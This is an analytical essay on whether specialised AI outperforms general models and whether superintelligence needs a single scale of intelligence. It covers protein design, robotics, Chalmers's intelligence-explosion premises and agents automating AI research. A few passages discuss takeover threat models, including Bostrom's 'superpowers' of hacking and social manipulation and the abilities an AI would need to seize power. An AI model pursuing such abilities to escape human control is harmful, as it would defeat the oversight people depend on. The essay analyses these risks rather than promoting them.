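OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. LeCun and his coauthors list this definition twice in their table of failed definitions, once attributing it to the DeepMind researchers who had discussed it. They call it inconsistent in the first entry, and in the second they say that nobody can assess it because the list of tasks keeps growing. The second objection has some force, since deciding what counts as "most" work requires a way to count jobs and value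 each one. But researchers can estimate performance from a sample, as the Remote Labor Index does with freelance projects.

The same objection applies to SAI. The list of tasks humans can do is also growing, and testing how fast a system learns a task usually takes longer than testing whether it can already do it. For tasks humans can't do, people would first have to agree on which ones are useful. Goldfeder and colleagues leave that to others, so their definition is unfinished by their own third requirement.

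## Whether specialised systems beat general ones

Goldfeder and colleagues draw advice for engineers from their criticism of AGI. They write that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry. An AI "folds" a protein by predicting its shape from the order of the amino acids, the chemical units that make up its chain. Goldfeder and colleagues expect a system that does both jobs to do each worse than a specialist would. The evidence supports them for some jobs and not for others, depending mainly on how much the jobs have in common and how large the general model is.

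### The finite energy argument

Goldfeder and colleagues imagine a system with a fixed amount of energy, B, for learning. If it divides B equally among N tasks, each gets B/N, which approaches zero as N grows. A system that spends all of B on a few tasks will do better at those. The argument rules out a system that is good at literally everything. It is much weaker against a system that learns ten tasks, or ten thousand, because it assumes that nothing learned for one task helps with another.

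Suppose ten tasks each take 10 units of training to learn separately, but 8 of those units go to skills that all ten tasks require, such as understanding instructions. Ten specialists need 100 units in total, because each has to learn the shared skills. One generalist learns them once and then needs 2 more units for each task, for a total of 8 + (10 × 2) = 28. If the tasks had only 5 units in common, the generalist would need 55. If they had nothing in common, it would need 100, the same as the specialists.

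The argument does hold for someone who cares about only one of the ten tasks. A specialist then needs 10 units instead of 28. A developer with 28 units could also spend them all on that task, whereas only 10 of the generalist's units help with it. The specialist will be better if the other 18 units still improve its performance, but they may not if data is scarce. A specialised protein system can learn from only about 250,000 structures that laboratories have worked out, however much computing power it has.

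Specialised systems also need less computing power. AlphaFold 2, the best-known specialised system for proteins, has about 93 million parameters, while large LLMs have hundreds of billions. That matters when a program must run millions of times a day or answer within a fraction of a second on a car's own computer.

Budgets are rarely equal, however, because a company can sell a general model to customers in every field and so can afford to spend far more on it. In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg trained an LLM with 50 billion parameters on text that was about half financial documents. Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared it with GPT-4 in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023). On questions that require several steps of calculation from company reports, GPT-4 scored 76% and Bloomberg's model 43%. This shows that a specialised model can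 lose in its own field to a general model with a bigger budget, but not that generality itself helps, since GPT-4 cost far more to train.

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to evolution, since an organism that improves in one niche often does worse in another. One of their sources is Matthew Forister and colleagues' 2012 review of how insects specialise on particular plants. But Forister's team concluded that researchers were replacing theories of simple genetic trade-offs with more complicated ones. Generalists such as rats and crows are also thriving.

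They also make an argument about planning problems, some of which are so hard in the worst case that no computer could solve them in a reasonable time. A specialist can avoid these cases by accepting only certain kinds of problem. A general system can avoid many of them too, by recognising what kind of problem it has and choosing a suitable method.

### When tasks interfere

Training a system on one task can make it worse at another, which researchers call negative transfer. For example, suppose a model has one adjustable number, w, and its error is (w − 1)² on one task and (w + 1)² on the other. Two separate models, one with w = 1 and the other with w = −1, would each have zero error on their own task. A single model for both tasks has the lowest total error at w = 0, where its error is 1 on each task.

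A second adjustable number, v, solves the problem if the model can distinguish the two tasks. It can then use w + v for one and w − v for the other. With w = 0 and v = 1, both errors disappear. Interference therefore depends on how many adjustable numbers a model has, as well as on the tasks.

Interference between tasks can cancel the reduction in training in the earlier example. Ten tasks form 45 pairs. If each pair interfered enough to add more than 1.6 units of training, the generalist would need more than the 100 units that ten specialists need in total.

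Alexis Conneau and colleagues measured something similar in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2020). They trained language models of the same size on different numbers of languages. At first, adding languages improved results for those with little text of their own, an effect called positive transfer. But as the number of languages rose from 7 to 100, average accuracy on a test of logical inference fell from 71.8% to 67.7%. A wider model trained on 30 languages did about as well as the original trained on 7.

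Goldfeder and colleagues cite a 2017 survey by Sebastian Ruder for negative transfer, but much of that survey explains why training on several tasks at once tends to help. Both effects are real. Interference between tasks is a good reason to keep small models narrow, but a weaker one for large models, and the models developers present as general are the largest ones.

### What the experts in a mixture of experts do

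In an ordinary LLM, every token passes through the whole network. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain several alternative blocks, called experts. A small component called a router scores the experts for each token, sends the token to the few with the highest scores, and combines their outputs. Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral released in December 2023, has eight experts in each of these layers and uses two for each token, so each token uses only about 13 billion of the model's 47 billion parameters.

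Goldfeder and colleagues see such models as a sign that one set of parameters can't serve every task well. They argue that these models only seem general, and that their best performance comes from internal specialisation.

*Mixtral of Experts* (2024), by Albert Jiang and colleagues, found no obvious sign that the blocks called "experts" specialise in subjects such as biology or philosophy. The router divided biology abstracts and philosophy papers among the experts in nearly the same proportions. Its choices depended more on the form of the text. For instance, it sent the spaces that indent computer code to the same experts. Barret Zoph and colleagues had found experts for punctuation, verbs and proper names in an earlier model, *ST-MoE* (2022). In a version trained on several languages, the experts did not specialise by language.

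Some designs do divide the work by subject. *OLMoE* (2024), by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, describes a model with 64 smaller experts per layer, some of which handle far more than their share of scientific papers or code. The Chinese company DeepSeek made part of its network general by adding shared experts that process every token. These hold common knowledge, so the other experts don't each have to learn it. This avoids the same duplication as in the ten-task example, where the generalist learns the 8 common units only once.

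Developers also use experts for a simpler reason: to give a model more parameters without more computation for each token. This was the aim of William Fedus and colleagues, whom Goldfeder and colleagues cite. The success of their design shows that a model doesn't need to use all its parameters at once. It doesn't show that folding proteins and folding laundry need separate machinery, because in most of these models the experts don't correspond to fields, and every token still passes through the same layers between the experts.

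### Where specialists lead

Goldfeder and colleagues give AlphaFold as their main example of a successful specialist. In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. Its median error in the position of a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. DeepMind's researchers had designed the network around proteins, for example by having it compare each protein with its relatives in other species.

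AlphaFold's win is weak evidence against general systems, because the other leading entries were protein specialists too. Its later development suggests that some breadth helps. AlphaFold 3, which Josh Abramson and colleagues described in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. It was more accurate than tools built for just one of these combinations.

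Chess is a better case for specialisation. In August 2025 the data science platform Kaggle held a chess tournament for general-purpose LLMs, which OpenAI's o3 won. Magnus Carlsen, who commented on the final, estimated o3's rating at about 1,200. The best chess programs are rated around 3,600, and o3 would score about one point in a million games against them, according to the usual rating formula.

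The gap comes from training, not the type of network. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, to imitate the chess program Stockfish's judgements of positions from 10 million games. It had 270 million parameters and did not look ahead at possible moves, yet it reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people online. Little of what an LLM learns from ordinary text helps it choose a chess move, so chess nearly fits the energy argument's assumption that tasks have nothing in common.

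The most successful specialised AI in the physical world is Waymo's driving system. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles driven up to June of that year, and found that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers. The cars give more than half a million rides a week.

The same report describes the system's limits. On 11 November California barred the cars from freeways after several had driven into a section closed for construction and one had tried to go around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says nobody was hurt, then paused its driverless freeway rides across the country. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, one for a fault it could not yet fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

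Waymo's record shows how a specialised system compares with people, not with a general AI model, because no general model has driven a comparable distance. Waymo's failures suggest that broader knowledge might help. A driver who knows what roadworks and police officers are for can cope with a closure unlike any they have seen. In *EMMA* (2024), Jyh-Jing Hwang and colleagues at Waymo tried to use such knowledge by turning Google's general model Gemini into an experimental driving system. Training it jointly to plan the car's path, detect objects and map the road improved its results on all three tasks. But it could process only a few images at a time and needed a lot of computing power, so specialised engineering still had the advantage on the road.

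### From the Olympiad to laundry

Goldfeder and colleagues write that AI's milestones often came from intense work on one field, even in areas that seem to require general intelligence. Mathematics looked like another example in July 2024, when Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. They solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

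A year later, general-purpose models did better. An experimental OpenAI model and a version of Gemini each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limits.

Part of this improvement came from a year of progress in AI, and specialists had improved too. Aristotle, Harmonic's system for producing formal proofs, also solved five problems in 2025. The Gemini entry was not purely general, because Google had given it a collection of good solutions and some hints on how to approach Olympiad problems. It is fair to conclude that general models caught up with specialists in a field where specialists had led. In November 2026 Claude, also a general model, helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

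Robotics offers more direct tests, because researchers can train the same design on data from one robot or from many. The Open X-Embodiment project (2023) pooled more than a million recorded movements from 22 kinds of robot. As with languages, positive transfer was greatest where data was scarce. On robots with little data of their own, a small model trained on the pool succeeded about 50% more often than the methods that the robots' own laboratories had developed. Where a robot already had plenty of data, this small model did no better than one trained on that robot alone, but a much larger model had enough capacity to benefit from the pool.

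Even laundry-folding robots can benefit from training on other tasks. In *π0* (2024), Kevin Black and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence started with a general model of images and text, trained it on some 10,000 hours of data from several kinds of robot doing many tasks, and then trained it further on particular chores, including folding clothes. The resulting laundry-folding system was specialised, although most of its training did not involve laundry. This approach worked better than training the same design on a difficult chore alone.

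LeCun favours this approach in science. In his conversation with Manyika, he said that the models that work well for proteins are "really specialized" and that he hoped for more generic ones. For fields with little data, he suggested training a generic model on many sources and then adjusting it to the particular experiment. This position is milder than the slogan about proteins and laundry, and the robot results support it.

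Adapting a general model to a specialty does not always improve it. In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), Daniel Jeong and colleagues compared medical LLMs with the general models they were built from. When both models were given three worked examples before each medical question, the medical model did better in only 12.1% of comparisons, tied in 49.8% and did worse in 38.2%. The models in each pair were the same size, so size can't explain the result.

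A comparison from 2026 gives specialised models slightly more support. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* presents a model tuned for biology and drug discovery. In OpenAI's own tests, it beat the general GPT-5.4 on six of the eleven tasks in LABBench2, which covers work such as reviewing literature and designing protocols, according to heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind*. If the two models were equally good and chance decided each task, GPT-Rosalind would still win at least six half the time. It also scored 75.1% on BixBench, a test of biological data analysis, which was the highest score of any available model. Tuning may have helped with some kinds of work much more than with others.

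### Protein design by GPT-6

Two months later OpenAI tested its general GPT-6 models on protein design. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, the company reported that they could design new proteins using only reasoning and ordinary code. Specialised models still helped with parts of the laboratory work.

In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins and had to design small proteins that would attach to them. It wrote code that generated the small proteins' shapes. A specialised model, SolubleMPNN, then proposed a sequence of amino acids for each shape, and other specialised models helped to choose which candidates to make. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that the research company Onava tested 322 candidates and 35 attached to their targets. Of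 those 35, 18 attached to one target and only one attached to another.

In a second experiment, GPT-6.2 wrote the sequences itself for small proteins whose shapes it was given. Success ranged from 75 of 88 designs for one target to 8 of 59 for another. For three unpublished shapes, 14 of 107 designs attached to their targets. Two successful sequences for the same unpublished shape differed at 44 positions. According to Infobae, OpenAI takes this as a sign that the model was not just repeating what it had memorised. Some scientists still suspect that training data explains part of the results, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*.

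OpenAI also ran tests by computer. The table combines them with the first laboratory result.

| Task | General model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Build a protein around a given structural feature | 43.7% (unreleased model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Design a protein with a given overall shape | 18.9% (unreleased model) | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Predict how a small molecule attaches to a protein | about 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
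| Design shapes that attach to a target in the laboratory | 10.9% (GPT-6.2, with specialised help) | 19% (RFdiffusion) |
| Predict a whole structure from its sequence (score from 0 to 1) | 0.38 (unreleased model) | 0.93 (ESMFold2) |

The 19% comes from the original RFdiffusion paper, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). The two laboratory figures are not fully comparable, because success rates depend on how strictly researchers filter the designs beforehand and on what they count as attachment. On the first task in the table, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion, and only OpenAI's unreleased model was clearly ahead. RFdiffusion dates from 2023, and protein designers now use a third version, so the general models were not always competing with the best specialised systems.

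The specialist is far ahead in the last row, which covers the task that made AlphaFold famous, predicting how proteins fold. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效* gives both scores and describes this task as the general models' obvious weakness. Two structures usually need a score above 0.5 to count as the same overall fold, so the general model typically gets even the rough shape wrong. Taken literally, then, the slogan holds for now. But general models have matched or beaten specialists at several related tasks, without a separate model for each. Joy Jiao, OpenAI's head of life sciences research, said that specialised systems are still necessary for key stages, UA.News reports.

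### The bitter lesson

In a 2019 essay called *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that AI methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a field. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this lesson and see no conflict with their case for specialised systems. As computing power grows, they write, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a protein-folding system, but the system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins.

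The two views are compatible. DeepMind's AlphaZero used one general method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, with no human knowledge beyond the rules, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so each resulting player was a specialist. Sutton's main examples (chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision) also concern how to build a system for one field, not whether one system should cover several.

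Growing computing power also weakens the case for specialisation. The energy argument depends on a fixed budget, and tasks interfere with each other because a model has limited capacity. More computing power relaxes both limits. OpenAI's scores for predicting whole protein structures rose from 0.16 for GPT-5.6 to 0.26 for GPT-6.2 and 0.38 for the unreleased model, according to HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功*. Three scores are too few to show whether general models will reach 0.93. Specialists will gain from more computing power too, but they have little room left to improve on a scale that ends at 1.

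### General models that use specialised tools

A general model can use specialised programs for part of a task. *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test in which two general models, Claude Opus 4.8 and a preview of Mythos, had to design small proteins that attach to 15 targets. The models chose where on each target to attach, ran existing protein-design programs and selected the best candidates. Two outside companies made and tested 1,320 designs. Of these, 354 attached, including at least one for 14 of the 15 targets. Overall success rates ranged from about 23% to 35%, depending on the model and set-up, while Anthropic puts the usual rate in the field at 10 to 15%.

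When the Mythos preview handled one target at a time, 40% of its designs for the target RBX1 worked. Human entrants in an earlier competition had managed 3.7%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* (2026). The comparison was not controlled. Diario TI's *Claude dirige campañas de diseño proteico con herramientas abiertas* notes that no human experts ran a matching campaign with the same tools and budget, and that Claude had access to the results of four of the six earlier competitions used for comparison.

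The experiment also seems to show that focus helps, though extra computing time may explain some or all of the improvement. The Mythos preview succeeded with 26.7% of its designs when it worked on all its targets in one session, and with 35.1% when it had a separate session for each. The separate sessions allowed up to 2,500 hours of computing on a specialised chip per target, compared with fewer than 1,000 on average in the joint session. Anthropic used the same general model each time rather than training a specialist for each target.

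Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, reads the result as a success for specialised models. He argues that Claude coordinated programs that protein designers already use, and did not suddenly learn the physics of proteins. Its instructions ran to about 30,000 tokens, and he thinks only a couple of thousand people could have written them. He expects no single model to take over biology, because the field is too varied and specialised tools are still better at many parts of it.

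This fits part of what Goldfeder and colleagues recommend: building strong specialists and combining them where necessary. They want engineers to design the coordination between specialists instead of taking it for granted. In Anthropic's experiment, people did some of that work by writing the instructions, and the general model did the rest by choosing which programs to run, in what order and on which designs.

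Goldfeder and colleagues also allow that one system could match a protein specialist if it "internally recovers specialization", by using separate modules or sending different tasks to different parts. This exception makes their claim very hard to test, because whenever a general system succeeds, someone can credit specialised parts inside it or the specialised tools it used. By the same reasoning, someone could maintain that nobody can be good at both tax law and arithmetic by crediting an accountant's arithmetic to the calculator. To make the claim testable, they would have to state in advance what would count as a general system beating a specialist.

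Anthropic's experiment supports LeCun's view that specialised tools are valuable, since Claude relied on them to generate the proteins, but it also counts against the stronger advice that different jobs need different AIs. The model that ran the protein programs can also write software and analyse chemical samples, and could in principle direct a laundry robot through another tool. A general model can start using a better specialised program without learning the field from scratch. Progress could therefore come from many separate fields, as LeCun expects, and still make a single system more capable.

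## Whether the idea of superintelligence needs a single scale

LeCun denies that intelligence has a single scale, and he uses this to argue against the idea that a superintelligent machine will suddenly pull far ahead of people. Those who expect such a machine have often pictured intelligence as a line with animals, people and AI placed along it. Most of their argument works without the line, but only if progress in one ability brings progress in others. LeCun's objection would be strong if the argument needed the line.

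### Where the scale appears

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers traces the basic argument for an intelligence explosion to the British statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion".

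His definition doesn't use a scale of intelligence. It requires a machine to beat everyone at every intellectual activity. In a passage collected by organism.earth, he gave machines the advantage in speed and accuracy, and people the advantage in imagination. He needs a ranking only for designing machines, because each machine has to be better at that than its designer was.

Eliezer Yudkowsky explicitly placed minds on a single line in 2008. He wrote that the village idiot and Einstein, whom people think of as opposite ends of the scale of intelligence, are almost at the same point on a scale that covers all possible minds. Nick Bostrom drew a similar line in *Superintelligence* (2014) and compared AI to a train that is unlikely to stop at Humanville Station. On this view, an AI that has climbed slowly to the level of the village idiot could pass Einstein soon afterwards.

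That conclusion depends on the distances between levels of intelligence as well as their order, and the distance across the human range differs between abilities. A chess program first beat a person in a tournament game in 1967, and Deep Blue beat the world champion 30 years later. AI progressed much faster in mathematics. In 2023 GPT-4 scored only four out of ten against the standard of a well-educated adult, and in November 2026 Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Combining these distances into one requires deciding how much each ability counts.

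Bostrom relies on a scale most heavily in his formula for how fast AI will improve, which Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, sets out and criticises:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled design effort that goes into improving AI, and recalcitrance is the effort that each unit of improvement takes. In one version of the model that uses these two quantities, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months. These figures make sense only if intelligence is a quantity with a true zero.

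Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom did not rely on a single scale. He listed six "superpowers", including hacking, social manipulation, technology research and the ability to improve AI, and argued that a machine able to improve AI could use that ability to acquire the other five. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* is therefore right to claim only that predictions of an intelligence explosion sometimes rely on ranking minds on a single scale.

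### Kelly's many dimensions

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, rejected the single scale in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). He doubted that anyone could rank animals as different as parrots, octopuses and blue whales by intelligence. Since intelligence has many dimensions, he concluded, "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He expected AI to produce many kinds of new minds, each better than people in some ways, but none better at everything. He pointed out that machines have beaten human muscles at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

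Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, answered with a baseball analogy in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, published by the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. Playing center field takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every professional center fielder is far better than Felten at each of them, and is therefore a better center fielder. In the same way, a machine could be more intelligent than a person by being superior in every dimension. A reader objected that everyone knows which skills make a center fielder, whereas nobody has an agreed list for intelligence. The lack of a list makes it hard to declare that superintelligence has arrived, but it doesn't make the concept meaningless.

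Kelly also wrote that, because of trade-offs, a mind that does everything cannot do each thing as well as a specialist. Even if this is true, it would not stop a machine from surpassing people, because people are generalists too. A general machine could be worse at each task than a machine specialised for that task and still be better than every human at all of them.

His argument about limits has a similar gap. He noted that no physical quantity is known to be infinite and asked why human intelligence might not already be at the maximum. But superintelligence requires only that the maximum be well above the human level. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached the limit. Human brains have to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and neither restriction applies to a data centre.

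Kelly's best argument is that no machine, however intelligent, can work out how cells age by reading the existing literature, because someone has to do the experiments. He called the belief that only a lack of thinking power holds up progress "thinkism". His objection to it does not depend on how many dimensions intelligence has.

### Chollet against Yudkowsky

François Chollet's *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) takes a position close to LeCun's. Chollet cited the no free lunch theorem to argue that there is no general intelligence, and held that humans are specialised in being human, just as octopuses are in being octopuses. He suggested that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. He also argued that people with exceptionally high IQs do not gain exceptional power over the world, and that it takes a whole civilisation to build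 an AI, so no single AI could build a better one alone.

Yudkowsky replied point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. To show that some minds are more general than others, he compared ways of predicting a coin. One rule always gives heads a probability of 73%, which is ideal for a coin with that bias and poor for most other coins. Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of (heads so far + 1)/(flips so far + 2), which is 5/6 after four heads and no tails. After a couple of hundred flips of the 73% coin, it does almost as well as the fixed rule, and it can also learn any other bias. But if the sequence keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on a probability of one third for heads, while a person notices the pattern and predicts every flip.

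The three predictors can be ranked from lowest to highest as the fixed rule, Laplace's rule and the person. Laplace's rule and the person each do almost as well as the predictor before them on the problems it handles, and succeed on many more. Yudkowsky established this by assuming only that the world contains patterns, without using an intelligence score. He compared species in the same way, noting that people can walk on the Moon and octopuses cannot.

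On IQ, he answered that all humans have essentially the same brain design, so we can learn little from the differences between them about what other designs could do. No person could work out the strategy of Go alone and then beat the world's best players, but AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that knew only the rules, did so in three days. He also argued that many minds working together do not always outperform one very good one, citing an online match in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who were coordinating their moves.

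These replies refute the claim that an intelligence explosion is impossible, which is all Yudkowsky said he was trying to do, but they give less reason to think one is likely. AlphaGo Zero could practise on millions of games because a computer can simulate Go perfectly. Nobody can simulate a cell, an economy or a new AI model that exactly with so little computation.

Chollet also claimed that self-improving systems, such as science, make only linear progress. Yudkowsky countered that the world economy has grown exponentially. But exponential growth can be slow. Thorstad calculated that something growing at 2% a year needs almost 350 years to become a thousand times larger.

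### Pinker and the simulated Einstein

Steven Pinker raised a different objection in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), an exchange published by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose. On this definition, there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and he expected no all-powerful algorithm, "just better and better gadgets". He found most definitions of AGI either circular, because they rely on the word "smarter", or mystical.

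Aaronson replied with an example instead of a definition. 4gravitons' *Einstein-Years* (2022) recounts that he asked his readers to imagine an AI that simulates Einstein's brain, then to imagine it running a thousand times faster. The example avoids the question of scales because the fast Einstein has the same abilities as the original and more speed, so it ranks above him however anyone weighs one ability against another.

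It is less clear how much a fast Einstein would achieve. Einstein worked on general relativity for about eight years, from 1907 to 1915. At a thousand times the speed, he would have needed about three days. Astronomers then waited until the eclipse of May 1919 to confirm that the Sun bends starlight as he predicted, and faster thinking would not have brought the eclipse forward. Developing and confirming the theory took about eleven and a half years in total, and would still have taken about three and a half. But Einstein could check his theory against the orbit of Mercury at once, using measurements that were decades old. Kelly's point about experiments therefore applies to some discoveries much more than to others.

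Pinker is right that no system can be good at attaining every goal in every environment, but superintelligence in the usual sense only requires a machine to be better than people at attaining the goals people have, in the world they live in.

### Superintelligence as dominance

All of this suggests that superintelligence can be defined without a single scale. A machine is superintelligent if it far outperforms the best humans on each of the tasks that matter.

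The definition still requires a list of tasks, and the right list depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether machines could replace all human workers has to include childcare and plumbing. Someone worried about an AI seizing power needs a shorter list, perhaps hacking, persuasion, planning and the ability to earn money. A machine could be superintelligent on the short list and very bad at plumbing. LeCun's reply to Elon Musk, which pointed to cars and robots, gives a good reason to deny that AI dominates people on the long list, but it does not settle the question for the short one.

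Whether a machine counts as superintelligent also depends on whether it is compared with individuals or groups. Good compared his machine with any individual, but people usually do difficult work in groups. A machine could surpass every individual biologist and still achieve less than all biologists together.

Felten concluded that if machine intelligence remains a bundle of separate abilities, machines will overtake people in one ability after another rather than at a single moment. LeCun would welcome that conclusion. How long the process takes depends on how strongly the abilities are connected.

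### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers's main argument does assume a scale. He writes AI for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ for one more intelligent than any human, and AI++ for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

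Each premise holds only if nothing gets in the way, such as a war or a decision not to build the machines. He supports the first by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to copy, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. The second follows if people build AI by a method they can improve, as they usually can with software, and the third is Good's argument.

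A many-dimensional view threatens all three premises, because every one of them compares whole minds. Chalmers saw this and rebuilt the argument without intelligence. He needs one ability, G, that amplifies itself, and another, H, that people care about. His example for G is programming ability. The new premises are these:

1. People can create systems with more of G than they have themselves.
2. Whenever G increases, the ability to create systems with G increases at least in proportion.
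3. A large enough increase in G will always produce some increase in H.

If the first machine has 10% more of G than its makers, then by the second premise every later generation gains at least another 10%. After 49 generations, G is more than a hundred times the human level. By the third premise, H rises too.

Chalmers's argument requires only a ranking of single abilities, not of whole minds. Its premise about creating systems with more of G is therefore fairly safe, since machines already exceed people at many single abilities. The premise about proportional growth also needs a scale for G with a true zero, because a 10% increase is meaningless without one. Joel Michell would doubt that programming ability has such a zero. Chalmers concedes a version of this problem. He writes that for any measure on which the argument works, another measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, will make it fail.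 If G doubles with each generation, its logarithm rises by the same amount each time, so the same machines seem to make only steady progress.

Thorstad's criticism also depends on the choice of scale. He cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, as evidence that intelligence grows slowly. But ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a program whose rating rises steadily has exponentially improving odds. Whether its ability grew linearly or exponentially depends on whether ability is measured by rating or by odds.

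The many dimensions of intelligence cast the most doubt on the premise that H rises with G. Better programming might not bring better judgement about people, for example. Chalmers calls it an open question whether such abilities rise together, and offers two ways to weaken the requirement. First, they need to rise together only in some type of system that people can build, not in all minds. Second, G needn't improve H in the same machine, as long as it improves the ability to create other machines with H. For example, a machine that programs brilliantly but knows nothing about driving might still write an excellent driving system.

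If H does follow G in every ability on a list, machines will also come to dominate people on that list. Suppose machines will overtake the best humans at programming when G has tripled, at biology when it has grown tenfold, and at housework when it has grown fiftyfold. They will then dominate people on all three about four doublings after overtaking them at programming. This takes about four years if G doubles every year, and about four months if it doubles every month. So even if LeCun is right that abilities arrive one at a time, the last may follow the first too quickly for that to be reassuring.

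### Whether growth would continue

Even if G is a valid quantity, its growth may level off. Chalmers considers diminishing returns the most serious obstacle within AI itself. If a first gain of 10% leads to a gain of 5%, then 2.5% and so on, the total never exceeds about 21%. He thinks this is unlikely, and gives the example of Turing, whose ability to design things was only a little greater than an average person's but who designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing important.

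Thorstad answers that one example from the beginning of computing cannot show that returns will stay high through many generations, because the easiest discoveries come first. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but worse at designing intelligent systems. The second criticism weakens the original argument more than the rebuilt one, which is not stated in terms of intelligence.

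His main evidence is that good ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, engineers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, but their research productivity fell by a factor of eighteen. But the same figures can support the opposite conclusion. Each of the about 21 doublings in that period required only around 14% more research effort than the one before. If every doubling had also doubled the supply of researchers, progress would have sped up. People who expect an intelligence explosion think that AI, unlike chips, will do the research that improves it. The outcome then depends on whether the supply of research grows faster than the problems get harder.

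### AI research as the ability that amplifies itself

The obvious candidate for G is the ability to do AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) has the most detailed figures on this ability in AI. Between March and October, the share of research tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The table shows success rates for particular kinds of work. Two of the figures come from the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

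| Type of work | Tasks completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

AI research ability evidently consists of several skills. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise since March may not be entirely due to better models.

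A research project needs all its steps to work. Suppose one project requires an agent to launch a training run, monitor it and write the code to serve the finished model, and that success at each step is independent of the others. The chance that it manages all three alone is 0.35 × 0.79 × 0.25, or about 7%. Improving its weakest skill would help most. If the agent became as good at writing serving code as it is at monitoring, the chance would rise to 22%, while perfecting monitoring, its strongest skill, would raise it only to 9%.

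In practice, people take over where agents fail, so a weak step slows a project down instead of ending it. Thorstad, crediting Philippe Aghion and colleagues, points out that if nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth stays as it was, the whole process is only ten times faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes the same effect and predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' time. In AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, Chollet says he doubts an intelligence explosion because when someone improves one part of a system, another part becomes the bottleneck.

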